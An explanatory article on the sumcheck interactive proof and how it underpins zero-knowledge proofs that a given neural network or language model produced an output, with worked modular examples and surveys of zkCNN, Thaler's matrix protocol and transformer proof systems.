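# The sumcheck protocol as a building block for verifiable machine learning

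## How sumcheck lets a verifier check a very large sum

The sumcheck protocol lets a prover convince a verifier that a very long sum has a stated value, while the verifier does almost none of the adding. *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1990) introduced the protocol in complexity theory. Engineers now use it in systems that prove which neural network produced a given output, because most of a neural network's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and each entry in a matrix product is a sum.

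People want such proofs because they often use large models that someone else runs. A client sends a prompt to a hosted language model and gets text back. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which describes a proof system for language models, notes that the client cannot tell from that text which model wrote it, whether the host stored the weights (the numbers that training produced) more coarsely than advertised, or whether the answer stops early. The client could check all this by running the model itself, but it rarely has the hardware and, for a closed model, does not have the weights. Auditors often face the same problem. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a way to audit trained models, describes outsiders who have only a model card (the developer's own description of the model) or an API endpoint to work from.

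In a proof system, the host is called the prover and the client is called the verifier. The prover makes a claim and supports it, and the verifier checks the claim with far less computation. In an interactive proof, the two exchange messages, and the verifier chooses some of its messages at random. The soundness error is the largest probability that the verifier accepts a false claim, whatever the prover does.

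All the arithmetic takes place in a finite field, a finite set of numbers with exact addition, multiplication and division. The usual example is the integers modulo a prime. Modulo 97, the numbers run from 0 to 96, and 123 counts as 26 because 123 = 97 + 26. Two more terms matter after the sumcheck step. A polynomial commitment is a short fingerprint that fixes a polynomial and later lets the prover prove the polynomial's value at a chosen point. A proof is zero knowledge if it reveals nothing beyond the truth of its statement.

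### The claim and the rounds

Let g be a polynomial in n variables over a finite field F, with degree at most d in each variable. The prover claims that

Σ g(x) over all x in {0,1}^n = c,

where {0,1}^n is the set of all strings of n zeros and ones. There are 2^n such strings, so with 30 variables the sum has more than a billion terms.

Sumcheck gets rid of one variable per round. In round 1 the prover leaves the first variable free, adds up g over all 0/1 settings of the others, and sends the resulting one-variable polynomial

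g₁(X) = Σ g(X, x₂, …, xₙ) over all (x₂, …, xₙ) in {0,1}^(n−1).

If the prover is honest, g₁ has degree at most d, so d + 1 field elements are enough to specify it. The verifier checks that the degree is at most d and that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = c, since these two values should be the two halves of the original sum. If either check fails, the verifier rejects. Otherwise, it draws a random element r₁ from the whole field and sends it to the prover as a challenge.

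The claim is now that Σ g(r₁, x₂, …, xₙ) equals g₁(r₁). This has the same form as the original claim, with one fewer variable. The prover sends g₂(X), and the verifier checks that g₂(0) + g₂(1) = g₁(r₁) and draws r₂. They repeat these steps for each remaining variable. After n rounds, the claim is that g(r₁, …, rₙ) equals gₙ(rₙ). The verifier evaluates g once at (r₁, …, rₙ) and accepts if the values match.

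The verifier draws its challenges from the whole field, not just from 0 and 1, so the final point almost always lies outside the set over which the original sum runs. This makes cheating easier to detect, because false values for a few terms of the sum change the polynomials at nearly every point of a large field.

According to a 2020 blog post from ZKProof, an initiative to standardise zero-knowledge proofs, the verifier's work for a polynomial g of low degree is proportional to n plus the time to evaluate g once. A verifier working alone would need 2^n evaluations. For n = 30 and d = 3, the prover sends 120 field elements, or under two kilobytes in a field of about 2^124 elements. The prover still has to add up every term. But according to lecture notes from Georgetown University, the number of terms halves with each round, so for a fixed degree the prover's total work stays within a constant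 factor of computing the sum without a proof.

### A worked example modulo 97

Take g(x,y) = 3xy + 2x + y + 1. Its values at (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) are 1, 3, 2 and 7, which add up to 13.

The honest prover claims that the sum is 13 and sends g(X,0) + g(X,1) = 7X + 3. The verifier evaluates this polynomial at X = 0 and X = 1, gets 3 and 10, and confirms that they add up to 13. It then draws the challenge 5, so the new claim is 7·5 + 3 = 38. The prover sends g(5,Y) = 16Y + 11, whose values at 0 and 1 are 11 and 27, which add up to 38. The verifier draws the challenge 7, and the claim becomes 16·7 + 11 = 123, which is 26 modulo 97. Finally, the verifier computes g(5,7) = 105 + 10 + 7 + 1 = 123, which is also 26 modulo 97, and accepts because the two values match.

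If the prover instead claims that the sum is 14, it cannot send 7X + 3, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 13, so it sends 8X + 3, whose values add up to 14.

| Step | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed sum | 13 | 14 |
| First message | 7X + 3 | 8X + 3 |
| Check at 0 and 1 | 3 + 10 = 13 | 3 + 11 = 14 |
| Running claim after challenge 5 | 38 | 43 |
| Second message | 16Y + 11 | 21Y + 11 |
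| Check at 0 and 1 | 11 + 27 = 38 | 11 + 32 = 43 |
| Running claim after challenge 7 | 26 | 61 |
| Verifier's own value of g(5,7) | 26 | 26 |
| Outcome | accept | reject |

The false claim passes both round checks and fails only at the last step. Any competent cheating prover can get this far, because it can always find a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to the required sum. MIT's lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026) show the same thing with an example modulo 7. The round checks only force the prover to carry its error forward until it becomes an error about one value of g, which the verifier can look up.

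### Why a false claim rarely survives

The proof relies on the fact that two different one-variable polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points. Their difference is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d, so it has at most d roots.

Suppose the claimed sum is false. The honest first polynomial adds up to the true sum, so the prover has to send a different one, and at a random challenge the two agree with probability at most d/|F|, where |F| is the number of elements in the field. If they do agree, the prover has, in the words of Dankrad Feist's *SUMCHECK Quickie*, "hit the jackpot": the running claim is now true, and it can answer honestly to the end. If they do not agree, the running claim is still false and the prover faces the same problem with one variable fewer. A prover that never gets lucky arrives at a false statement about g(r₁, …, rₙ), and the verifier's own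 evaluation exposes it. To escape, the prover needs luck in at least one of n rounds, so

soundness error ≤ nd/|F|.

For the example, this bound is 2·1/97, or about 2 percent. The exact probability is slightly lower. The lines 8X + 3 and 7X + 3 meet only at X = 0, so a cheating prover succeeds whenever the first challenge is 0. After any other first challenge, it succeeds for only one of the 97 possible second challenges. It therefore succeeds for 97 + 96 = 193 of the 9,409 possible pairs of challenges, while the bound allows 194.

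An error bound of two percent is far too high for real use, but a larger field lowers it. Solberg draws the challenges from a field of about 2^124 elements, so with 30 variables and degree 3 the bound is 90/2^124, or about 2^-117.

This argument relies only on counting roots, so it needs no cryptographic assumption and holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power. It does require both parties to keep to the order of the messages. A prover that knew in advance that the first challenge would be 5 could send 50X + 79. Modulo 97, the values of this polynomial at 0 and 1 add up to the false sum 14, but its value at 5 is the true one, 38, so the prover could be honest from then on. Any method of running sumcheck without a live verifier must also keep the prover from predicting the challenges, an issue that arises in proofs of whole models.

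The verifier must also check the polynomial's degree. Modulo 97, X^96 equals 1 for every X except 0. A prover that falsely claims 14 could therefore send −X^96 + 7X + 4, which equals 4 at X = 0 and 10 at X = 1, and matches the honest 7X + 3 everywhere except at 0. Without a limit on the degree, this prover would succeed with probability 96/97.

Slips of this kind occur in published proof systems. Garvía Bosshard, Bootle and Sprenger (2024) cite several in *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol*, including a system whose designers understated the cheating probability. In response, they proved sumcheck's soundness and its completeness (an honest prover with a true claim always succeeds) in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks every logical step by machine. Their theorem uses the total degree of g, which is 2 in the example because of the term 3xy, so it would give a bound of 4/97.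 They note that using the largest degree in any single variable gives the tighter bound. Their proof covers the mathematical protocol, so it does not protect an implementation that omits the degree check.

### What sumcheck leaves undone

Sumcheck reduces a claim about 2^n values of g to a claim about one value, which must still be checked. The verifier can compute this value directly when g is a short public formula, as above. But if g encodes the weights of a neural network, evaluating it requires reading all the weights. A client may not have the computing resources to do this, and the host may refuse to share the weights.

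The false run above shows how much depends on this step. Its messages are the same ones an honest prover would send for another polynomial, 4xy + 2x + y + 1, whose sum really is 14. Until the final evaluation, the verifier cannot tell that the prover is using the wrong polynomial. For a hosted model, that polynomial could represent a cheaper model with different weights.

The prover can state the value of g and support it with another sumcheck, which ends in a claim about a simpler polynomial. This can repeat for many steps, but in machine learning it usually ends at the inputs and the weights. At that point the verifier relies on a polynomial commitment, a fingerprint of the weights that the prover published before learning any challenge. The prover proves the value of the committed polynomial at the random point. If it could choose the polynomial after seeing the challenges 5 and 7, it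 could pick one that equals 61 at that point.

Commitments also keep the proof short. Without them, a prover claiming that "there exist weights that produce this output" would have to send the weights. ZKProof's post notes that sumcheck alone does not make the proof asymptotically shorter than the data claimed to exist.

A proof that relies on a commitment gives a weaker guarantee. Cryptographers call it an argument, meaning that convincing proofs of false statements may exist, but finding one would take an impractical amount of computing power. Thaler (2022), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, describes this as the field's standard approach: designers start with a protocol that is secure against any prover, then add cryptography to make it short and, optionally, private. The bound nd/|F| still holds within such a system, but the soundness of the whole system also depends on the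 security of the commitment.

Plain sumcheck is not zero-knowledge, so privacy needs separate work. Suppose the verifier in the example does not know the four coefficients of g. One honest run gives it three independent linear equations in the coefficients, and a second run with a different first challenge determines all four. If the coefficients were a company's model weights, the two runs would reveal them to the verifier. Designers therefore have to change the protocol's messages. Jauregui and Miyamoto (2026) do this for a network of verifiers in *Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck*. They use the usual test, which requires that an efficient procedure with no access to the prover's secrets can generate almost the same distribution of messages that the verifiers see. Methods for hiding the weights of a whole model are covered with the systems that use them.

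### From the permanent to IP = PSPACE

The inventors of sumcheck wanted to know which statements have interactive proofs, and did not have these uses in mind. Showing a legal three-colouring of a map proves that one exists, but nobody knows a comparably short certificate that a map has none. Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992) recall in the journal version of their paper that theorists generally expected interaction to help little with the hardest claims that no solution exists.

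Their own result concerned the permanent of a matrix of zeros and ones. The formula for the permanent is that of the determinant without the minus signs, and no fast way to compute it is known. The verifier expands the permanent along the first row, which leaves it with claims about several smaller matrices, and then merges these claims two at a time. To merge the claims about matrices C and D, it asks the prover for the permanent of C + x(D − C) as a polynomial in x, checks the values at x = 0 and x = 1 against the two claims, and continues with the matrix at a random x. The sumcheck step uses the same check at 0 and 1 and the same move to a random point. For an N × N matrix, the verifier takes fewer than N² such steps, each with an error probability of at most N/p, where p is a prime larger than N!.

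Leslie Valiant had already shown that computing the permanent is as hard as any problem of counting solutions, and Seinosuke Toda had shown that counting is at least as hard as every problem in the polynomial hierarchy. The hierarchy is a series of problem classes that begins with NP, where a solution is easy to check, and coNP, where the task is to show that no solution exists. Since the permanent has an interactive proof, so does every problem in the hierarchy, including showing that a colouring is impossible.

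The sum over {0,1}^n appeared shortly afterwards. László Babai and Fortnow, and independently Adi Shamir, bypassed the permanent by turning a logical formula into a polynomial, in which "not A" becomes 1 − A and "A and B" becomes the product AB. The polynomial is 1 where the formula is true and 0 where it is false, so its sum over all 0/1 inputs counts the satisfying assignments. Babai gives the protocol in this form in *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* and records how quickly the results followed one another. Nisan wrote to friends on 27 November 1989 that the permanent has a proof with several separated provers, the version with one prover went out by e-mail on 13 December, and a message from Shamir with the subject line "IP=PSPACE" arrived on 26 December.

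In *IP = PSPACE*, Shamir (1992) proved that the statements with efficiently checkable interactive proofs are exactly those that a computer can decide with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. The obstacle was that each "for all" in a logical statement doubles the degree of the polynomial representing it, and a higher degree means longer messages and a larger soundness error. Shamir rewrote the statements to keep the degree low.

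These theorems allow the prover unlimited time, and according to MIT's notes, Shamir's prover may need exponentially more time than the computation it is proving, which is too slow for any company serving a model. Sumcheck needs much less computation because the prover's work grows only with the number of terms in the sum. This made the protocol attractive again once people tried to build working systems. Thaler (2025) argues in *Sum-check Is All You Need* that fast general-purpose provers get their speed from sumcheck, which reduces both the amount of data they have to commit to and the work of proving that data valid.

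## Proving matrix products and convolutions

To use sumcheck on a neural network, an engineer has to turn the network's tables of numbers into polynomials and find a sum that relates each layer's output to its input and weights. A matrix product needs only one such sum.

### The multilinear extension of a matrix

The multilinear extension of a table is the unique polynomial, of degree at most one in each variable, that agrees with the table at all 0/1 inputs. Take an n × n matrix A, where n is a power of two, and write the row and column numbers in binary. Each number has log n bits (logarithms here are to base 2), so the extension has 2 log n variables. Its formula is

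A(r,s) = Σ eq(r,i) · eq(s,j) · A_ij over all rows i and columns j,

where eq(r,i) is the product, over all bit positions t, of r_t·i_t + (1 − r_t)(1 − i_t). If r is a string of bits, eq(r,i) is 1 for row i = r and 0 for every other row, so the formula returns an ordinary matrix entry. At any other point it returns a weighted mix of all the entries.

For A = [[1,2],[3,4]] the formula gives A(x,y) = 1 + 2x + y, and for B = [[5,6],[7,8]] it gives B(x,y) = 5 + 2x + y. Setting x and y to 0 or 1 recovers the four entries of each matrix.

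A verifier can test whether two n × n matrices are equal by comparing their multilinear extensions at one random point. If the matrices differ anywhere, the extensions agree at that point with probability at most 2 log n/|F|.

### One sumcheck for a matrix product

Thaler (2013), in *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation*, showed how to check C = AB with one run of sumcheck. Each entry of C is a sum, C_ij = Σ A_ik·B_kj, and the extensions obey the same rule:

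C(r,s) = Σ A(r,k) · B(k,s) over all k in {0,1}^(log n),

for every r and s in the field, not just for strings of bits. Both sides have degree at most one in each coordinate of r and s, and they agree at all 0/1 points. Only one such polynomial exists, so they agree everywhere.

The prover sends C. The verifier picks random points r and s, computes C(r,s), and runs sumcheck with the prover on the polynomial A(r,K)·B(K,s). This polynomial has degree two in each coordinate of K because K appears in both factors. The run ends with one claim about A and one about B.

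In the example, C = [[19,22],[43,50]], whose extension is 19 + 24x + 3y + 4xy. Suppose the verifier picks row point 2 and column point 3, working modulo 97.

1. The prover folds the rows of A into one row, using the weights 1 − 2 = −1 and 2. It gets −1·[1,2] + 2·[3,4] = [5,6].
2. It folds the columns of B with the weights −2 and 3 and gets [8,10].
3. The product of the two vectors is 5·8 + 6·10 = 100, which is 3 modulo 97. The verifier's own value, C(2,3) = 19 + 48 + 9 + 24, is also 100.
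4. The prover sends the sumcheck polynomial (5 + K)(8 + 2K). Its values at 0 and 1 are 40 and 60, which add up to 100.
5. The verifier draws the challenge 4. The claims that remain are A(2,4) = 9 and B(4,3) = 16, whose product matches the polynomial's value there, 144.

Suppose the prover changes the last entry of C from 50 to 51. The extension gains a term xy, so the verifier computes C(2,3) = 106, or 9 modulo 97, while the sum over A and B is still 3. To pass the first check, the prover can add 6K to its polynomial, which makes its values at 0 and 1 sum to 106. At the challenge 4, this polynomial equals 168, or 71 modulo 97. The verifier rejects because the true values of A and B there, 9 and 16, multiply to 144, which is 47 modulo 97.

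This protocol predates zkCNN, a system for image-recognition networks that is sometimes credited with it. zkCNN's own advance is in proving convolutions, and Solberg divides the credit the same way.

Proving a matrix product takes little computation compared with the multiplication itself. For n = 4,096, computing C naively takes about 6.9 × 10^10 multiplications, which a host must do anyway to run the model. Proving the result adds work proportional to the 1.7 × 10^7 entries in each matrix, mostly to fold A and B into vectors. The prover then sends three field elements in each of 12 rounds and two closing values, for a total of 38 field elements. Thaler timed the protocol on 2,048 × 2,048 matrices. Multiplying them took 18.23 seconds with ordinary 64-bit integers and 73.65 seconds in a field of 2^61 − 1 elements. The proof added 0.13 seconds, and the verifier took 2.89 seconds.

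The protocol proves only that C equals AB modulo p. If the correct entry is 50, a prover working modulo 97 could report 147 and still pass the check. A designer therefore has to show separately that every entry stays within a range smaller than p. Solberg uses a prime near 2^31 and notes that a sum of 2^15 products of 8-bit integers can reach 2^29, so a small field leaves little room for larger sums.

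### When a random vector is enough

A much older check, due to Rūsiņš Freivalds, does not use sumcheck. The verifier picks a random vector x, computes Bx, then A(Bx), and compares the result with Cx. For n = 4,096, the three matrix-vector products take about 5 × 10^7 multiplications. In the example with the altered entry, the two results differ by the second entry of x, so the check misses the error only when that entry is 0, which happens one time in 97.

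| For n = 4,096 | Freivalds' check | Thaler's protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Prover's work after computing C | none | proportional to n² |
| Messages besides C | none | 12 rounds, 38 field elements |
| Soundness error | at most 1/\|F\| | at most 48/\|F\| |
| Verifier must read A, B and C | yes | no, if other proofs or commitments supply the three values |

Freivalds' check is a better choice than sumcheck when the verifier holds all three matrices and wants to check one product. It is simpler, has a smaller error, and requires no work from the prover.

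In a neural network, the verifier seldom holds all three matrices. One contains the weights, which the owner may want to keep secret, and C is usually an intermediate result that feeds the next layer. In Thaler's protocol, the verifier needs only one value of each matrix, and the remaining claim about the layer's input can become the starting claim for the previous layer. Thaler gives the example of repeated squaring, where k multiplications raise a matrix to the power 2^k. Freivalds' check requires the prover to send every intermediate matrix, while sumcheck requires at most the last one. For a proof about the diameter of a graph with a million nodes, Thaler puts the communication at kilobytes, compared with at least 10^12 machine words if the prover sends matrices.

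### Convolution as polynomial multiplication

Image-recognition networks rely on convolutions. A convolution layer slides a small grid of weights, called the kernel, across an image and, at each position, sums the products of the weights and the pixel values beneath them. This sliding sum is a polynomial product, and *zkCNN* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2021) bases its proof system for such networks on that fact.

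A convolution can be computed by multiplying two polynomials. In one dimension, sliding the kernel 5, 4 over the pixels 1, 2, 3 gives 5·1 + 4·2 = 13 and 5·2 + 4·3 = 22. If the pixels are written as 1 + 2x + 3x² and the kernel, in reverse order, as 4 + 5x, their product is 4 + 13x + 22x² + 15x³, and its two middle coefficients are the convolution. For an n × n image, the rows follow one another as coefficients of one long polynomial, and the kernel's rows start n places apart so that they line up with the image's rows.

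The standard fast way to multiply long polynomials is to evaluate both at N points, multiply the values point by point, and recover the coefficients of the product. The points are the powers of a field element ω, where N is the smallest positive integer with ω^N = 1. The fast Fourier transform (FFT) evaluates a polynomial at these points in about N log N steps, and the inverse FFT recovers the coefficients in about the same number of steps.

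The proof works backwards through the FFT-based convolution, starting with a claim about one value of the output's extension. A sumcheck for the inverse FFT reduces this to a claim about the pointwise products, and another sumcheck reduces that to claims about the two transformed polynomials. A sumcheck for each forward FFT then reduces these to claims about the image and the kernel.

### A sumcheck for the Fourier transform

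An FFT computes a_j = Σ ω^(jk)·c_k, where the c_k are the coefficients. This is a matrix multiplied by a vector, with the matrix F given by F_jk = ω^(jk), so the matrix identity applies:

a(r) = Σ F(r,k) · c(k) over all k in {0,1}^(log N).

Folding an arbitrary N × N matrix at the point r would take about N² steps, far more than the FFT itself. The Fourier matrix has a pattern that avoids this. Since ω^(jk) splits into one factor for each bit of j, its folded row does too:

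F(r,k) = Π (1 − r_t + r_t·ω^(2^t·k)) over t = 0, …, log N − 1.

In the factor for the highest t, the power of ω is either 1 or −1, so the factor takes only two values as k varies. The factor for the next lower t takes four values, and the number keeps doubling from there. The prover can therefore multiply the factors together in tables of 2, 4, 8 and so on up to N entries. For N = 2,048, the tables have 4,094 entries in total, compared with about 4.2 million in the full matrix. The survey *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) reports a reduction from order N² to order N.

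At the end of the sumcheck, the verifier needs the value of F at a point where k is also random, but the product formula holds only when k is a string of bits. The prover therefore uses further short sumchecks to prove this value, which raises the proof size and the verifier's time to order log² N.

Computing the transform takes on the order of N log N steps and proving it takes on the order of N, so Liu and colleagues describe their proof as asymptotically faster than computing the result. The proving time excludes computing the convolution, which the prover must still do first. The gain also matters less for the small kernels that most networks use. Applying a 3 × 3 kernel directly takes nine multiplications per output value, which is already linear in the size of the image.

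### ReLU and max pooling

Between convolutions, convolutional networks apply steps that are neither sums nor products. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and max pooling keeps the largest value in each small window. In a finite field, "negative" has no built-in meaning. For example, −6 and 91 are the same element modulo 97.

zkCNN handles both steps with bits that the prover supplies. *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024) describes the idea for ReLU as a sign multiplied by an absolute value. For −6, the prover supplies a sign bit of 1 and the bits 110 for the magnitude 6. The proof shows that each supplied b satisfies b(1 − b) = 0, so that it is 0 or 1, and that sign and magnitude together give the original value. The output is (1 − sign) times the magnitude, here 0.

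The number of magnitude bits has to be limited. With five bits, the largest magnitude is 31 and every value except zero has only one representation. Zero can have either sign, but this makes no difference. With seven bits, a dishonest prover could represent −6 as positive 91 and claim that its ReLU is 91.

For max pooling, suppose the window contains 3, 7, 2 and 5. The prover states that the maximum is 7, and subtracting each value from 7 gives 4, 0, 5 and 2. The product of these differences is zero, so the stated maximum is one of the four values, and a short bit decomposition of each difference shows that none is negative. If the prover states 8, the product is not zero. If it states 5, one difference is −2, or 95 modulo 97, which does not fit into a few bits.

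All these checks are sums and products, so sumcheck can prove them. But the prover has to commit to extra bits for every activation.

### The VGG16 experiment

Liu and colleagues tested zkCNN on a 15-million-parameter version of VGG16, a 16-layer image-recognition network. Proving one prediction took 88.3 seconds, the proof was 341 kilobytes, and checking it took 59.3 milliseconds. They report that zkCNN is 1,264 times faster than earlier schemes. According to the summary on the conference page for *zkCNN*, this is an estimate against a system called vCNN, which would have needed about 31 hours at that ratio. zkCNN was also 213 times faster than ZEN, another earlier system, on the much smaller network LeNet-5. In the first version of the paper, from May 2021, Liu and colleagues reported 163 seconds, 230 kilobytes and 172 milliseconds, so a comparison with zkCNN needs to specify the version.

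The system can also prove a secret model's accuracy on a public dataset, and the final version does this for VGG16 on 20 images. Such a proof establishes the model's accuracy on those 20 images but is weak evidence of its accuracy in general, because a model that is right 90 percent of the time will usually get 16 to 20 of them right.

TAMUCrypto's published code for the *zkCNN* paper lacks the complete zero-knowledge property, so it does not fully hide the weights. To run on several pictures, it duplicates a single one, and testing different pictures requires changing the code.

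### Faster proofs for convolutions

*Modular Sumcheck Proofs with Applications to Machine Learning and Image Processing* (Balbás, Fiore and colleagues, 2023) goes back to proving convolutions as matrix products, without the Fourier transform. In a 3 × 3 image with pixels numbered from 0 to 8, a 2 × 2 kernel covers four patches. Each patch becomes a row of a matrix, so the rows contain pixels (0, 1, 3, 4), (1, 2, 4, 5), (3, 4, 6, 7) and (4, 5, 7, 8). Multiplying this matrix by the kernel, written as a column, gives the convolution, and Thaler's protocol proves the product.

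This form suits real networks, whose layers have many channels, such as the red, green and blue values of a photograph. The layer adds up its results over all input channels, and the sumcheck includes this sum in the one it already checks. With an m × m kernel and c input channels, the protocol takes about 2 log m + log c rounds, regardless of image size or the number of output channels.

With d output channels and an n × n output, the prover's work grows as c(n²m² + m²d), compared with n²cd for zkCNN. For a 32 × 32 output, a 3 × 3 kernel and 64 output channels, these formulas give 9,792 and 65,536 units per input channel, ignoring constant factors. A large enough kernel reverses the advantage, because the matrix repeats each pixel in more patches.

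The measurements of Balbás and colleagues agree with this. On a single channel with a 4 × 4 kernel, their prover was five times as fast as zkCNN's and took 98 milliseconds for a 256 × 256 image. Their proofs ranged from 0.64 to 1.4 kilobytes, against 5.6 to 8.4 for zkCNN. For large kernels, zkCNN's prover remained faster. These figures exclude the polynomial commitment, which took another 191 milliseconds to create and 400 to open, and the step that proves the prover arranged the patches correctly. Balbás and colleagues note that sumchecks account for roughly two thirds of zkCNN's total proving time, so eliminating that time entirely would make the whole system only about three times as fast.

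*VerfCNN, Optimal Complexity zkSNARK for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Qu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol that proves a multi-channel convolution with prover work proportional to the size of the input and output, rather than to n²cd. The paper reports proving the whole VGG16 network in 12.6 seconds, which it gives as 6.7 times faster than zkCNN and about ten times the time needed to run the network on a CPU without a proof. The ratio to zkCNN depends on the machine and the code. *zkComposer* (2026) measured zkCNN at 67.0 seconds on VGG16, with 9.6 gigabytes of memory. Polyhedra, a company that develops proof software, lists about 2.2 seconds for VGG16 on one CPU core.

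Later work has tried to improve privacy as well as speed. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out that existing proofs for convolutional networks hide the weights but reveal the number and order of layers, the kernel sizes and the connections between layers. They propose proofs that keep this architecture private too.

In some recent systems, matrix products take up only a small part of the proving time. *Certified but Private* (2026), whose system proves guarantees about neural networks, reports proving times for small networks that classify handwritten digits. Matrix products took 0.35 of 45.08 seconds for a network with three layers of 20 units, and 8.54 of 106.95 seconds for one with three layers of 1,024 units. Lookup arguments took most of the time, 43.59 and 66.08 seconds respectively. They prove that values appear in a fixed table, which lets them handle steps other than sums and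 products.

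## Proving that a whole model produced an output

Large language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turn each token into a row of numbers, and update the rows in a series of layers. In each layer, attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP then processes each row separately. The final rows give a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the host uses these scores to pick the next token. Qwen2.5-32B, the main test model for Solberg's Sable, has 64 layers, rows of 5,120 numbers and a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens.

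The host can generate a reply as usual and prove it afterwards. Once the reply exists, one pass over the prompt and the reply gives the same scores as generating the tokens one at a time. To prove this pass, an engineer follows these steps:

1. Replace the floating-point model with an integer model.
2. Commit to the weights.
3. Pass a claim about the output back through the layers with sumcheck.
4. Prove softmax, normalization and rounding with lookup arguments.
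5. Open the commitments at the points where the claims end.
6. Replace the verifier's challenges with hashes.
7. Mask the messages if the weights are secret.

### An exact integer model

Floating-point arithmetic rounds after every operation, so the result depends on the order of the operations. With 32-bit numbers, (10^8 + 1) − 10^8 gives 0, while (10^8 − 10^8) + 1 gives 1. A GPU may change the order when it handles a different number of requests at once, and if this changes one token, all later tokens can change too. A proof needs a function with exactly one correct answer, so the host has to convert the model to integers and serve that version.

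*ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) describes the usual substitute, fixed-point arithmetic, which represents each number by an integer and a scale factor. Sable stores the weights as integers from −127 to 127 and rounds each row of inputs to the same range, using a power of two as the row's scale. For example, the row (300, −50) becomes (75, −12) with scale 4, so rounding changes −50 to −48. Because each row has one scale, the host can compute each dot product exactly and apply the scale once at the end.

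This rounding reduces accuracy. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, Solberg found that the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B gave the highest probability to the same next token as the 16-bit original at 86.3 percent of positions. Its perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, was 8.3 percent higher. About a third of this gap came from storing attention's queries and keys in 8 bits. The loss was smaller on benchmarks. Two Qwen3 models stayed within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Still, a long reply from the integer model will probably differ from the original's, and the proof covers only the integer model.

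### Choosing a commitment and a field

The prover commits to the integer weights once and reuses the commitment for many replies. The type of commitment largely determines the size of the field.

ZKTorch uses a pairing-based commitment called KZG, which represents a polynomial f by a single point on an elliptic curve. To prove that f(x) = y, the prover commits to the quotient (f(X) − y)/(X − x), which is a polynomial only if y is correct. These proofs are short, but the scheme needs a setup ceremony in which participants jointly generate a number that nobody may know. Chen and colleagues note that one honest participant is enough to keep the number secret. The field must also match the elliptic curve, so its elements have about 255 bits and each operation takes several machine instructions.

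Hash-based commitments need no ceremony and work with small fields. The prover treats a column of weights as a polynomial, evaluates it at twice as many points as are needed to determine it (a Reed–Solomon code), and hashes the results into a tree whose root depends on every value. Later, the verifier checks the tree at random positions. The proof is longer because it has to include the values at all those positions. Sable uses a 31-bit field, whose elements fit into one machine word.

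A 31-bit field is too small for the challenges because the soundness bound in the earlier 30-variable example would rise to one in 24 million. Sable therefore takes its challenges from a larger extension field, in which each element consists of four numbers from the small field.

### From the output back to the input

The GKR protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum checks a layered computation from the output back to the input, using sumcheck at each layer.

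The matrix example in the previous section ended with the claims A(2,4) = 9 and B(4,3) = 16. If B holds the weights, the prover proves the second claim by opening the commitment. If A is the output of an earlier layer, A(2,4) = 9 becomes the starting claim for that layer. The prover continues in this way to the first layer, whose input tokens the verifier knows.

A transformer often uses the same table f several times, which leaves several claims, such as f(z₁) = v₁ and f(z₂) = v₂. The verifier draws a random α, and one sumcheck proves

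Σ [eq(z₁,x) + α·eq(z₂,x)] · f(x) = v₁ + α·v₂ over all x in {0,1}^n.

This run ends in a single claim about f, which the prover can pass on.

Working backwards also lets the prover commit to less data. Attention compares each token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones. For 4,096 tokens, this produces 8.4 million scores per attention head, and Qwen2.5-32B has 40 heads in each layer. Sable does not commit to these scores, because sumcheck reduces claims about them to claims about the much smaller tables of queries and keys.

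The prover commits to the results of steps such as softmax and rounding. For 16,384 tokens, Solberg counts about 6 × 10^11 committed field elements, which would fill 2.4 terabytes at four bytes each. The prover therefore holds only one layer in memory at a time. It makes the commitments while going forward through the model, then proves the layers in reverse order, recomputing each layer's values along the way.

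### Lookup arguments

Softmax turns attention scores into positive weights that add up to one. It uses exponentials, which are not low-degree polynomials. The prover can commit to the result and use a lookup argument to prove that the input and the result appear together in a fixed table, instead of splitting values into bits as zkCNN does.

Sable uses a method called LogUp. For a list a₁, …, a_N and a table T, it tests whether

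Σ 1/(Z − a_i) over the list = Σ m(v)/(Z − v) over all v in T,

where m(v) is the number of times v occurs in the list. For the list 4, 4, 9 and the table {0, 1, 4, 9}, both sides equal 2/(Z − 4) + 1/(Z − 9). A 5 in the list would add 1/(Z − 5), which no choice of counts can produce on the right. The prover commits to the list and the counts, the verifier draws a random Z, and GKR proves both sums by adding the fractions in pairs. To look up an input x with its result y, the prover combines them into one number x + βy, where β is another random challenge.

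Rounding works the same way. To show that 22/8 rounds to 3, the prover looks up 22 + 4 − 8·3 = 2 in a table of the numbers from 0 to 7. If the prover falsely claimed 2, the value to look up would be 22 + 4 − 8·2 = 10, which is not in the table.

For softmax, the prover subtracts each score from the largest score in its row and looks up the exponential in a table. The table has no negative inputs, so the prover cannot understate the maximum. A separate check shows that the stated maximum is one of the scores. Normalization rescales each row by its size. The prover uses a sumcheck to prove the sum of the squares and looks up the reciprocal square root in a table.

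LogUp fails when a list is too long for the field. Modulo 97, a prover could include the false value 5 exactly 97 times, and these terms would sum to 97/(Z − 5) = 0. Sable's proof for 16,384 tokens makes about 7 × 10^11 lookups, more than 300 times p, so a single test would be unsound. Solberg splits the lookups into chunks of at most 2^30, about 650 at this length, each with its own committed counts.

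### Equations that hold only modulo p

The rounding test can also accept a wrong result because the arithmetic is modular. For example, a prover working modulo 97 could claim that 22/8 rounds to 15. The expression becomes 22 + 4 − 8·15 = −94, which is 3 modulo 97, and 3 is in the table.

A second lookup closes this gap by limiting the quotient. If the quotient must lie between 0 and 10, the expression lies between −54 and 26. No value in that range wraps around modulo 97 to an entry in the table, so only the correct quotient, 3, passes.

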